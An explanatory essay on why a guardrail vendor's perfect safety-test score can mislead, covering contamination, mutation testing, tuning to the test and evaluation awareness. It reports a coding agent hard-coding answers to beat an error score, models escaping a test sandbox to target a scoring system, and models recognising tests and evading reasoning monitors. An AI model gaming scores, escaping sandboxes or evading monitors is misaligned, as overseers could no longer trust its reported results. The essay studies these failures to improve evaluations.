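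In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of the agents' programs, 48 passed the 200-case test, and 21 of those failed later. Failures coincided on 429 of the million cases, against 115 expected. The most common shared mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by several companies' agents. Letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but it would have cut the average to less than one if the failures had been independent.

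Having one AI model build the guardrail and another write the attacks makes the test more independent, but the two models can still share mistakes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs by 12 models for 224 problems. When three programs from different models voted, they achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have given, compared with 27% for three programs from the same model. The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and attackers are likely to try unusual inputs. Models also share wrong beliefs. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

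The closest match to the vendor's situation is an AI model that writes both a program and its tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models, discarded those with obvious faults, and had the models write tests. A test caught a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Models caught about 14% of the faults when they wrote their tests after the faulty program, and about 25% when they saw only the task description. Prompting them to reason step by step, or to check their own tests, did not eliminate the difference.

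The five models were small or old, and the researchers chose faults that were hard to find, so today's best models may well catch more. The difference between 14% and 25% is more informative than either figure, because the same models wrote the tests in both conditions and only their exposure to the program changed. A vendor could easily reproduce the better condition by telling its attack writers what the guardrail must prevent without showing them its rules.

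### Measuring a suite's power

A vendor can estimate w by running the suite on systems it knows to be weak and counting how often the suite reveals the weakness.

The simplest check is a *positive control*, in which the vendor switches the guardrail off and runs the 700 inputs again. If the unguarded assistant refuses 600 of them, only the other 100 needed a guardrail to stop them. Counting only those 100 raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.43% to about 3%. The control also checks the grader, since a script that records a block when the assistant reveals the recipe is broken. Anthropic's browser test, described earlier, had this kind of control because it included runs with the safeguards off. A simulated baseline like the one in Microsoft's benchmark doesn't count as a positive control.

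A positive control shows that the attacks work against an undefended assistant, but a very crude filter might be enough to stop them. The vendor should therefore also run the suite on a bad guardrail, such as a list of 20 forbidden words. If the word list scores 700 out of 700, weak guardrails can pass the test, and the advertised score is very weak evidence that the product works well. A score of 300 would show that the suite can at least distinguish a crude product from a better one.

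*Mutation testing* checks whether a test suite can detect even small faults. The tester adds them to a working program one at a time and runs the suite on each faulty version, or *mutant*. A mutant that causes a test to fail is "killed", and the share of mutants killed is the mutation score. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) recommends this score over the usual measure, coverage, which records how much of a program the tests ran but not whether they checked the result. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, the models' tests ran at least 95% of the lines on average, whether or not the models had seen the faulty program, but missed most of the faults.

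*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) applies the method to software that controls AI agents. The software passed all 43 of its tests. The researchers then disabled five of its protective mechanisms in turn, and tests failed each time. Disabling one mechanism made 15 tests fail, but two of the others were each covered by only two tests. A score of 43 out of 43 doesn't show how uneven this coverage was. The paper acknowledges that five planted faults are too few to show that a suite is adequate.

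Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, plants faults in the written instructions that govern an agent. An AI model rewrites the instructions so that, for instance, the agent skips an identity check before it changes an account. A separate probe then checks whether the agent behaves differently, because some rewrites are harmless and a test suite shouldn't be penalized for passing them. About 87% of the planned faults took effect, and the suites caught between 86% and 100% of those.

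The invented vendor could plant 20 faults in its guardrail. Seven might each switch off the rule for one harm, and the suite should catch these easily because about 100 inputs would get through each time. The other 13 might be subtler. One might make the guardrail ignore messages in Welsh, and another might stop it from checking suppliers' emails. Suppose the suite catches all seven easy faults and six subtle ones, for a mutation score of 13 out of 20, or 65%. A guardrail with one fault like these would then get a perfect score 35% of the time, so w is 0.35 and the bakery's belief rises from 50% to 74%. If only the subtle faults are realistic, w is 7/13 and belief rises to 65%. Either way, the engineers can use the seven faults the suite missed to decide which attacks to write next.

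*Error seeding* uses the same planted faults to estimate how many real ones are left. If the suite finds real faults as readily as planted ones, then

real faults in total ≈ real faults found × faults planted ÷ planted faults caught.

Suppose the 45 successful inputs in the vendor's first run came from five real faults. The estimate based on the subtle plants is then 5 × 13 ÷ 6, or about 11 real faults in total. After the engineers repaired the five, about six would remain in the product that scored 700 out of 700. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, but it is more useful to a buyer than the estimate of zero implied by the perfect score.

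These methods have a weakness, because whoever plants the faults has blind spots too. If the vendor's engineers never thought of Welsh, they won't plant a fault that involves it, and the mutation score will be too high. Someone else should choose the faults, preferably from flaws that outsiders have found in similar products.

Mutation testing also assumes that the original program is correct and measures only whether the test suite detects changes to it. That may explain an apparent conflict in the evidence on AI-written tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) reports that AI-written suites detected planted changes about as well as the suites of Django and Pandas, two widely used software projects. Such changes depart from what the programmer intended. The faults in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues came from models misunderstanding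 the task, and a model that has misunderstood a task may write tests that confirm its misunderstanding.

Large companies already use mutation testing for safety work. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that planted 9,095 faults in Meta's Android apps and produced 571 new tests to catch them. The system concentrated on privacy faults that existing tests missed. In trials, Messenger and WhatsApp engineers accepted 73% of the tests they were offered. A guardrail vendor with 700 test inputs could do something similar on a small scale in a few days.

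### When builders write the sharpest attacks

Builders can object that they know their product better than anyone. The vendor's engineers know which checks they simplified to save time and which rule they argued about. An outsider with a few days and no access to the code might never find those weak points. On this view, the builders' own attacks should be harder to withstand than an outsider's, so a perfect score against them should be stronger evidence of safety.

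Schneier accepts a version of this. He thinks a cipher deserves attention if one of the world's best cryptographers designed it and failed to break it, because that person's failure is informative. His team spent more than 1,000 hours analyzing its own cipher, Twofish, and he credits the cipher's strength to that analysis more than to the design. Its members had already broken many other ciphers, and they also broke simplified versions of Twofish. Those breaks were positive controls, since they showed that the team's attacks could succeed when a weakness existed.

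The objection therefore holds when the builders have a record of breaking similar systems and can show that their attacks defeat weakened versions of the product. Even then, it applies mainly to flaws they understand, such as a badly written rule, because inside knowledge is little help in finding a harm that nobody at the company has imagined. Microsoft's engineers knew their agent toolkit thoroughly, yet outsiders found ways to bypass it.

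The invented vendor left some evidence in its favor out of the advertisement. In the first run, its engineers got 45 inputs past their own guardrail, so their attacks could expose at least some real flaws. A bakery that saw the log of that run and the results for the word list and the 20 planted faults could make a reasonable estimate of w.

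## Benchmark contamination

A worthless guardrail could pass most of the checks described so far. Suppose the vendor sold a program that stores the 700 test inputs and blocks any message identical to one of them. It would score 700 out of 700 and raise no false alarms. With the program switched off, many of the attacks would succeed, as a positive control requires. If someone planted a fault by deleting an entry, a test would fail, so the mutation score would be 100%. But the program would stop no attack outside the suite, even one that differed from a stored input by a single comma.

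*Contamination* is the presence of test cases, or close copies of them, in the material that developers used to train or build a system. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes how it inflates a score by giving the system information about the answer that does not come from the ability the developer claims. Exposure to test cases is therefore a problem when a vendor presents the score as evidence of how a guardrail handles new attacks. If the vendor claims only to block a list of known attacks, building the guardrail from that list is not a fault.

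Contamination also differs from tuning against a score. In the first run, 45 attacks got past the vendor's guardrail. Copying those attacks into the guardrail's training data would be contamination, whereas adjusting its threshold until it caught all 45 would be tuning, because no test text would enter the product.

### Routes into a safety score

Developers often train detectors on published attacks because those are easy to get. Meta trained its Prompt Guard 2 detectors on "a large corpus of known vulnerabilities", according to its *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists 22 public datasets used to train its prompt injection detector. They include a jailbreak collection published under the name jackhhao and a copy of data from the XSTest set of safe prompts. Testing the detector on either one would partly measure how well it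 had memorized its training data.

A model can inherit exposure to test data from the model it was built on. astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* is Protect AI's model, further trained on a public set of prompt injections to improve its recall on that benchmark. Recall, the share of attacks caught, rose from 36.7% to 81.7%. The developer also reports 98.7% recall on a "jackhhao" set, which it lists as a different dataset, for a combination of detectors that includes this one. If Protect AI trained its model on the same set, the detector may have inherited many of the answers.

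Training directly on a benchmark can raise a model's score on it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two versions of a small language model on general reasoning. One trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, and the other on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 10.8 percentage points higher on those benchmarks.

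Reworded copies are harder to notice. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for benchmark questions restated in different words. Every question in one programming benchmark had at least one such duplicate. They then trained the model on reworded copies of half of a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half. It stayed flat on a related benchmark, although the model had been close to guessing there before the training. When reworded copies made up only four in 10,000 training items, roughly the rate in real training data, accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. The effect varied between benchmarks, but it suggests that the vendor couldn't repair a contaminated suite just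 by deleting the leaked inputs.

Splitting the suite at random would also put rewordings of the same idea in both halves. Suppose the vendor trained its guardrail on a random half of the 700 inputs and tested it on the other half. Each test input has nine rewordings, and the chance that all nine also land in the test half is about 0.2%, so on average fewer than one of the 350 test inputs would have no reworded copy in the training half. To prevent this, the vendor would have to keep all ten wordings of each idea in the same half.

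Contamination can also come from using one language model to write both the training data and the test. If the vendor asked a model for 10,000 training attacks and later for 700 test attacks, the two batches would tend to share scenarios and phrasing even if they had no sentences in common. The guardrail would then be tested on the kind of attack it was trained on. Angulo and colleagues call this "distributional" contamination, and keeping the 700 inputs secret wouldn't prevent it. They suggest rewriting the test items in ways that shouldn't affect the score, such as by changing names and numbers, and publishing the scores on both versions.

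A guardrail with no training data can also be contaminated. An engineer might copy a distinctive phrase from a test input into the guardrail's list of forbidden phrases. The program that stores all 700 inputs is the extreme case. A search of training data would miss this kind of contamination, so someone also has to compare the test suite with the guardrail's rules.

AI agents can also find answers during the test itself, by searching the web or the files around them. Angulo and colleagues point out that whether this happens varies from run to run, so a benchmark's author can't rule it out in advance. They cite an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that they had been targeting the scoring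 system.

### New prompts for ten guardrails

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models for signs of contamination, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B gave the right verdict on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that some guardrails may have trained on the public prompts, and he recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they handle new prompts.

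Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. Harmless prompts, which a guardrail should allow, made up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only ten of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allowed every prompt would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of about 32 points with no contamination.

Young's totals allow a rough recalculation for harmful prompts alone. The table's last two columns give ranges because he doesn't report how each guardrail handled the ten harmless new prompts.

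| Guardrail | Right verdicts, public prompts | Right verdicts, new prompts | Attacks caught, public | Attacks caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains after the correction, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap almost disappears. Granite's small gap is also less impressive than it seems, because Granite missed about half of the attacks in both groups, and random guessing would produce no gap either.

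The new prompts may also have been harder. Young describes the public ones as openly harmful and the new ones as resembling ordinary professional requests. One of his examples asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. The bakery's owner might have good reason to ask that, so a guardrail might be right to allow it. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favor styles of attack he expected to work, and that the gap doesn't prove contamination.

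Qwen3Guard and WildGuard lost most of their lead over the weaker products on the new prompts. They may have memorised the public prompts, or they may have learned to recognise only openly harmful requests. A fairer test would use freshly written prompts that are as openly harmful as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard still caught about 90% of those, the subtlety of the new prompts would be the better explanation for the lost lead. If it caught far fewer, contamination would be.

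### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used existing prompts instead of writing new ones. He combined 18 public datasets, containing about 105,000 attacks and harmless messages, to train and test simple detectors that read a language model's internal activity. He trained the detectors on all but one dataset, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. Testers usually set aside a random portion of the combined data instead.

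He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless message. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the AUC was 0.996 by the usual method and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four underlying models, the usual method inflated the AUC by 0.080 to 0.165.

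Even an official test set overstated how well the detector handled unfamiliar data when the training items came from the same source. The detector correctly classified 99.5% of the official test items in one collection of attempts to extract a password after training on other items from that collection. Without that training, it correctly classified 79.4% of a sample from the collection.

Fomin found no attack that appeared in more than one dataset, so copying between datasets can't explain the inflation. The detectors may instead have learned to recognise where a message came from. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless messages, so a detector could often classify a message correctly by recognising its source. A program trained to identify a message's source was right 96.6% of the time. But the gap was still 12.5 points for five datasets that mixed attacks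 and harmless messages in less extreme proportions.

Leaving out a dataset also removes useful training material, which could account for part of the gap. When Fomin withheld both of his collections of plain harmful requests at once, instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. He also disabled 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but the result hardly changed, so he doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Whatever the cause, the lower figure is more relevant to the bakery, because its attackers won't draw their messages from the vendor's datasets.

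The invented vendor could adapt this method to its 70 ideas. An engineer would rebuild the guardrail using nine of the ten ideas for each harm, then test it on every wording of the tenth. Repeating this ten times would test every idea on a guardrail built without it. The engineer must never have read the suite, because anyone who had would remember the attacks being left out.

### A perfect score that fell to zero

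*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a small attack detector built at Quickium Technology, a Brazilian company. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. The detector scored 0.92 on 50 items that a language model had written for the company, and 0.714 on 200 unseen items from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The paper discloses partial leakage in the 50 items, because the model that wrote them may have reproduced well-known attacks.

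Tuning the threshold on the test items also raised GuardNet's scores. GuardNet scored 0.77 on the 50 items at the default threshold, and the researchers reached 0.92 by trying other thresholds on the same items. They chose the best threshold for the 200 items in the same way, so the score of 0.714 is also inflated. At that threshold, GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful requests but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones. Since half of the 200 items are harmless, a program that flagged everything would score 0.667.

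Protect AI's detector scored 1.000 on the 50 items, better than GuardNet, but 0.000 on the 200. Neves and colleagues treat this as evidence of memorisation. However, Protect AI built the detector to catch prompt injection and warns in the model card that the detector "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The harmful items in JailbreakBench are mostly direct requests, which contain no hidden instructions for such a detector to find.

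Fomin ran the same detector on two other collections of plain harmful requests, and it caught none of them, but it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a password. The zero therefore probably means that Neves and colleagues tested the detector on a job it wasn't built for. Their paper is also wrong to list zero as the detector's best possible score, because a threshold low enough to flag everything would have given 0.667.

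The perfect score is harder to explain because the 50 items included jailbreaks, which Protect AI says its detector doesn't catch. The detector's training data did contain public jailbreaks, and the language model that wrote the test may have produced similar ones. Or the items may just have been easy. Neves and colleagues say the items overlap with public data but don't measure how much. Searching Protect AI's 22 datasets for close copies would have given better evidence of contamination than the fall to zero.

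### Detecting contamination

The simplest way to find copies is to look for shared strings of text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, moving forward one word at a time, and counts how many occur in the training data. It classes an item as clean if fewer than 20% of its strings occur there, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. A vendor could run such a search on its own training data and rules in an afternoon.

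Overlap search misses reworded duplicates. "Please tell me how your bakery makes the house cake" and "I'd like the recipe for your signature sponge" are requests for the same secret but share no string of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters, including those that developers had used for GPT-4, Claude and Olmo 3, to the reworded duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Filtering can also miss exact copies. At least 49.5% of one logic benchmark's test set appeared word for word in Olmo's training data despite the developers' filtering, an error they have since corrected.

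Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they have to infer its contents from the model's behavior. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a test that compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in shuffled orders. A clear preference for the published order suggests that the model trained on the file. The test can't detect reworded items, or items that entered the training data one at a time. Other methods test whether a particular item was in the training data, but *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) notes that such tests can be noisy for large models. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) adds that small wording changes can alter the results. These methods generally need the probabilities a model assigns, but a customer testing a commercial guardrail may see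 only "blocked" or "allowed".

A *canary string* is a unique sequence of random characters that the author of a test puts in its files. Honest developers can search for it and exclude those files from training. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on the files or on something that quoted them. But a canary works only if copies of the test include it, and someone who copies the attacks into a spreadsheet often leaves it out. A guardrail that only returns verdicts can't be checked this way, because it can't output the string even if it has learned it.

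A date split compares a guardrail's results on attacks published before and after its developers finished collecting training data. Worse results on the newer attacks may indicate memorisation, but those attacks may also be harder. If results don't fall, memorisation is still possible, because a new attack can follow an old template. The method also requires knowing when data collection ended, which outsiders usually have to take from the developers, and whether the developers have updated the guardrail since.

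Testers can also write new items, as Young did, or reword old ones. If a guardrail has memorised the old wordings, more attacks should succeed with new ones. But language models are sensitive to wording even without contamination. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, each in several equivalent wordings. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but on up to 23% of questions, a model's usual answer to the reworded versions switched between right and wrong compared with its original answer. In one case with 23% switched, the average didn't change at all. Rewording made some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, whereas pure memorisation would mostly make correct answers wrong.

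The study didn't cover guardrails, but its result creates a problem for anyone who rewords a suite with a perfect score. Rewording can only lower a perfect score, so if the vendor's guardrail blocked 670 of 700 reworded inputs, the 30 misses could reflect ordinary sensitivity to wording. To check for contamination, the vendor would also need to reword a comparison group of similar attacks that the guardrail blocks but that played no part in building it. If rewording let through 30 attacks from each group of 700, there would be no sign of contamination. Contamination would be a likely explanation if 30 got through from the suite and only five from the comparison group.

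Few developers publish enough for a reader to judge whether a benchmark was contaminated. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 documents that reported AI test results, including benchmark papers and developers' reports on their models. Only 5% fully stated what the testers had done about direct contamination, and none addressed all the types in the researchers' classification. The two readers who coded the documents often disagreed, so the percentage is approximate. The researchers propose publishing a short form with each score, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. A vendor that trained its guardrail from scratch could search its own data for direct copies of test items and would rarely need to answer "unknown" about them, but a vendor that started from another company's model might be unable to check.

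## Teaching to the test

*Teaching to the test* means adjusting a system until it passes a particular test. It can give a vendor a misleading perfect score even if no test inputs were copied into the product. An engineer moves a threshold, widens a rule or rewrites an instruction, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Some of the changes kept this way will also stop new attacks and others won't, but all of them raise the score.

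### The repair loop

The hypothetical vendor needed two rounds of repairs to raise the number blocked from 655 to 700. After the engineers read the 45 failures and changed some rules, the guardrail blocked 690. Then they worked on the last ten until it blocked those too.

Different repairs could have produced those numbers. The engineers might have noticed that most of the attacks that got through were long messages, and made the guardrail stricter with those. Or they might have had it compare every outgoing reply with the recipe. If someone outside the team then wrote 700 new attacks, the guardrail might block 657 of them with the first repair and 692 with the second, even though it scored 700 on the old suite with either one.

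The engineers had also decided to keep making repairs until nothing got through, so the final score mostly shows that they finished. A weak guardrail would also have reached 700, perhaps after a few more rounds. In the Bayesian calculation, the chance w that a weak guardrail gets a perfect score is therefore close to 1, and a buyer who started at 50% should stay there.

The first run is more informative because the guardrail could have done well or badly on it. But the best figure would come from running the finished guardrail once on attacks its engineers had never seen. If they then fixed the failures, they would need another set of unseen attacks to test the new version.

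A recent case shows the loop at a large company. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. All the variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

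The repair was worth making, and OpenAI may have fixed the underlying cause. But a perfect refusal rate on the benchmark that exposed the problem can't show whether the model would refuse other requests. SecureBio published both results, so readers can at least take this into account.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, described the general problem in 1975. He was writing about monetary policy, where statistical relationships that had held for years broke down once the authorities relied on them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) quote his original sentence at the start of *The Leaderboard Illusion*: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

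Guardrails that block more test attacks usually block more real ones, as long as both results depend on how good the guardrail is. Engineers can also raise the score by fixing individual test failures, but the more they do this, the less reliably the score predicts how well the guardrail blocks real attacks.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a paper from the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was school achievement tests, which he thought could be useful indicators under ordinary teaching but lost that value when high scores became the aim.

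Campbell's second point, about distortion, also matters to the bakery. If customers buy because of a perfect score, the vendor has a reason to spend a week of its engineers' time on the last ten inputs instead of on finding out what the guardrail does with messages in Welsh.

### How a held-out set wears out

The usual protection is a *held-out set*, a group of test cases that the builders neither see nor tune against. It works well once, but if the builders check their score on it after every change and keep the changes that help, they are tuning against it even though they have never read the cases.

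An extreme example shows how much a vendor can learn from total scores alone. Suppose a held-out set contains 50 attacks and 50 harmless messages, and a vendor submits 101 filters that decide by coin toss. Each gets about 50 verdicts right. Whenever a filter scores below 50, the vendor reverses all its verdicts, which raises the average score to about 54. The vendor then combines the filters by taking a vote on each message.

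The combined filter will get about 79 of the 100 held-out messages right, or about 99 if it combines 1,001 coin-toss filters. On new messages, it will still be right half the time. Each filter's score gave a little information about which verdicts were correct, and the vote combined that information. Engineers don't work this way, but anyone who tries hundreds of small changes and keeps the ones that raise the score is collecting the same kind of information.

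In 2015, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called the *reusable holdout*. Developers can use the held-out set only through a program, which compares each version's score on their training data with its score on the held-out set. If the two scores are close, the program repeats the training score, so the developers learn nothing new about the held-out cases. If the scores differ, it gives the held-out score with random noise added. It also limits how many times it will reveal such a difference. The held-out set therefore stays reliable for many more questions.

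This method would be of limited help to the vendor. The noise would obscure a difference as small as that between 690 and 700. More importantly, the method hides the attacks, and engineers usually need to read an attack before they can repair the weakness it exposed. Once they have read it, they can use it as a regression test but no longer as unseen evidence.

The source of the unseen cases also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for an earlier model in the series, describes a fixed set of jailbreaks written by AI attackers. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had produced no training data for the model. This is a stronger check than holding out some prompts from an attacker the model had trained against.

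OpenAI's prompt injection tests were more closely tied to training. The company trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used it for internal evaluation, where the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. On 1,810 attacks selected by the outside company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%. Gray Swan's attacks may have been harder, so training against GPT-Red may explain only part of the difference, or none of it.

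### Publishing the best of many versions

Developers can also raise a score by testing several versions and publishing the one that scores best. If each version has a 3% chance of a perfect score, and the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one of 27 gets a perfect score is about 56%.

The number 27 comes from a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The site let companies keep such results private. The paper's conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made public one model, which ranked second.

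The version on the leaderboard also differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was customised to appeal to human voters. They added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten their rules.

To see how much private testing could raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to LMArena's leaderboard. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise.

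The operators were right about the noise, but noise is why picking the best score inflates the result. With margins of error of about 20 points, the highest score among 27 identical models would be roughly 20 points too high on average. More votes shrink the effect. LMArena estimated it at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and objected that a larger figure in the paper came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. The paper gives two figures for that simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, so its real-world experiment is better evidence.

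The operators also defended private testing by saying it helps companies find their best model. That is true if "best" means the one voters prefer, but a model that voters prefer for its style may not be better at other tasks. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they saw little benefit on other tasks. The operators pointed out that the benchmark was a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI model. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the gain on the live site, though it does show that a model can improve on one kind of test without improving much on other tasks.

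The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, allows every provider to test several variants before release. The score of a model tested anonymously stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. The site still shares the results of unreleased variants only with their makers, whereas Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and cap the number of variants.

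The new votes are a good remedy for lucky scores because they come after the company has made its choice. A guardrail vendor with a fixed test suite has no similar source of new evidence, since rerunning the same 700 inputs after release will give the same flattering result.

### Coding agents and a visible score

Unlike engineers, AI agents can repair test failures all day without getting tired. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents work unsupervised to improve a score. The task was to identify which verses of the Quran appeared in an error-filled transcript of a recitation, and to divide the transcript by verse. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments, and kept a change only if it lowered the error score.

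OpenAI's Codex reached an average error of 0.007, against 0.078 for Anthropic's Claude Code. The gap was much smaller after 13 experiments, which is about when Claude stopped. Codex continued and wrote special cases for the recordings it still got wrong. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers typed directly into the code, while Claude's contained none. One program matched a single garbled transcript to its answer. Codex had moved from tuning its programs to copying answers into them, without being told to do either.

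The test made this easy because the agents could see their score on every recording and the failure report printed the right answers. For a second study, the researchers held out 107 of the 258 recordings, told the agents so, removed the answers from the report and isolated the runs from one another. The typed-in verse numbers disappeared, but because the researchers made all four changes at once, the study can't show which of them mattered.

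Codex still tuned heavily to the recordings it could see. In one run, its error was 0.0075 on those recordings and 0.087 on the held-out ones, more than ten times as high. A vendor that published the first figure would have greatly understated the error customers could expect.

The researchers had predicted that Codex's solutions would transfer badly, and they were mostly wrong. Codex did better than Claude at identifying and dividing verses on the held-out recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. It lost on the overall score only because one run mistook a recording of something else for a recitation, and the test had just two such recordings. Three runs per agent on a single task are too few to show much about the two products in general. But the result is a reason not to assume that a heavily tuned guardrail is bad, even though its tuned score is a poor estimate of its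 quality.

### Models that recognise a test

A new test protects against tuning by engineers, but some AI models can tell that they are being tested and may then behave differently. In *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Nolan (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. It told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls this *oversight gaming*. The company measures metagaming only in the model's written reasoning, so it would miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

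This makes some of GPT-6 Astra's best results harder to interpret. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut in the test system. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target this test, although it did penalise cheating on other tasks. That makes it less likely that training for this specific test explains the result, but Astra might still have suspected a trap. OpenAI warns that the result does not establish how Astra would behave in real settings.

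Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects future models in the series to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. That prediction goes beyond the findings he lists.

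To detect whether a model recognizes a test, Anthropic examines its internal activity as well as its words. An investigator with tools for reading that activity examines each test transcript, and a judge rates how strongly awareness of the test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the level at which awareness affected a real choice. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32% and 36%.

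Those percentages don't show that Mythos behaved better because it noticed the test. A model that notices a test might also take more risks because it thinks nothing real is at stake. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect, which a buyer would need to know to correct the score.

Suppose the bakery's assistant recognises 90% of the 700 inputs as tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other 70 inputs test its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.43% to about 4.2%. If it recognises all 700, a perfect score sets no limit on that rate.

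A model may recognize any fixed suite as a test, including one written by a university or a government laboratory, because an outsider's test can look just as artificial as the vendor's. This matters most for AI agents and other capable models. A guardrail that matches text against fixed rules can't recognize a test, so its score doesn't need correcting for this, although the score of the assistant behind it might.

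Test recognition also casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. If a model gives the recipe away in a test, the tester has found a real weakness, but if it refuses, it might have done so only because it noticed the test.

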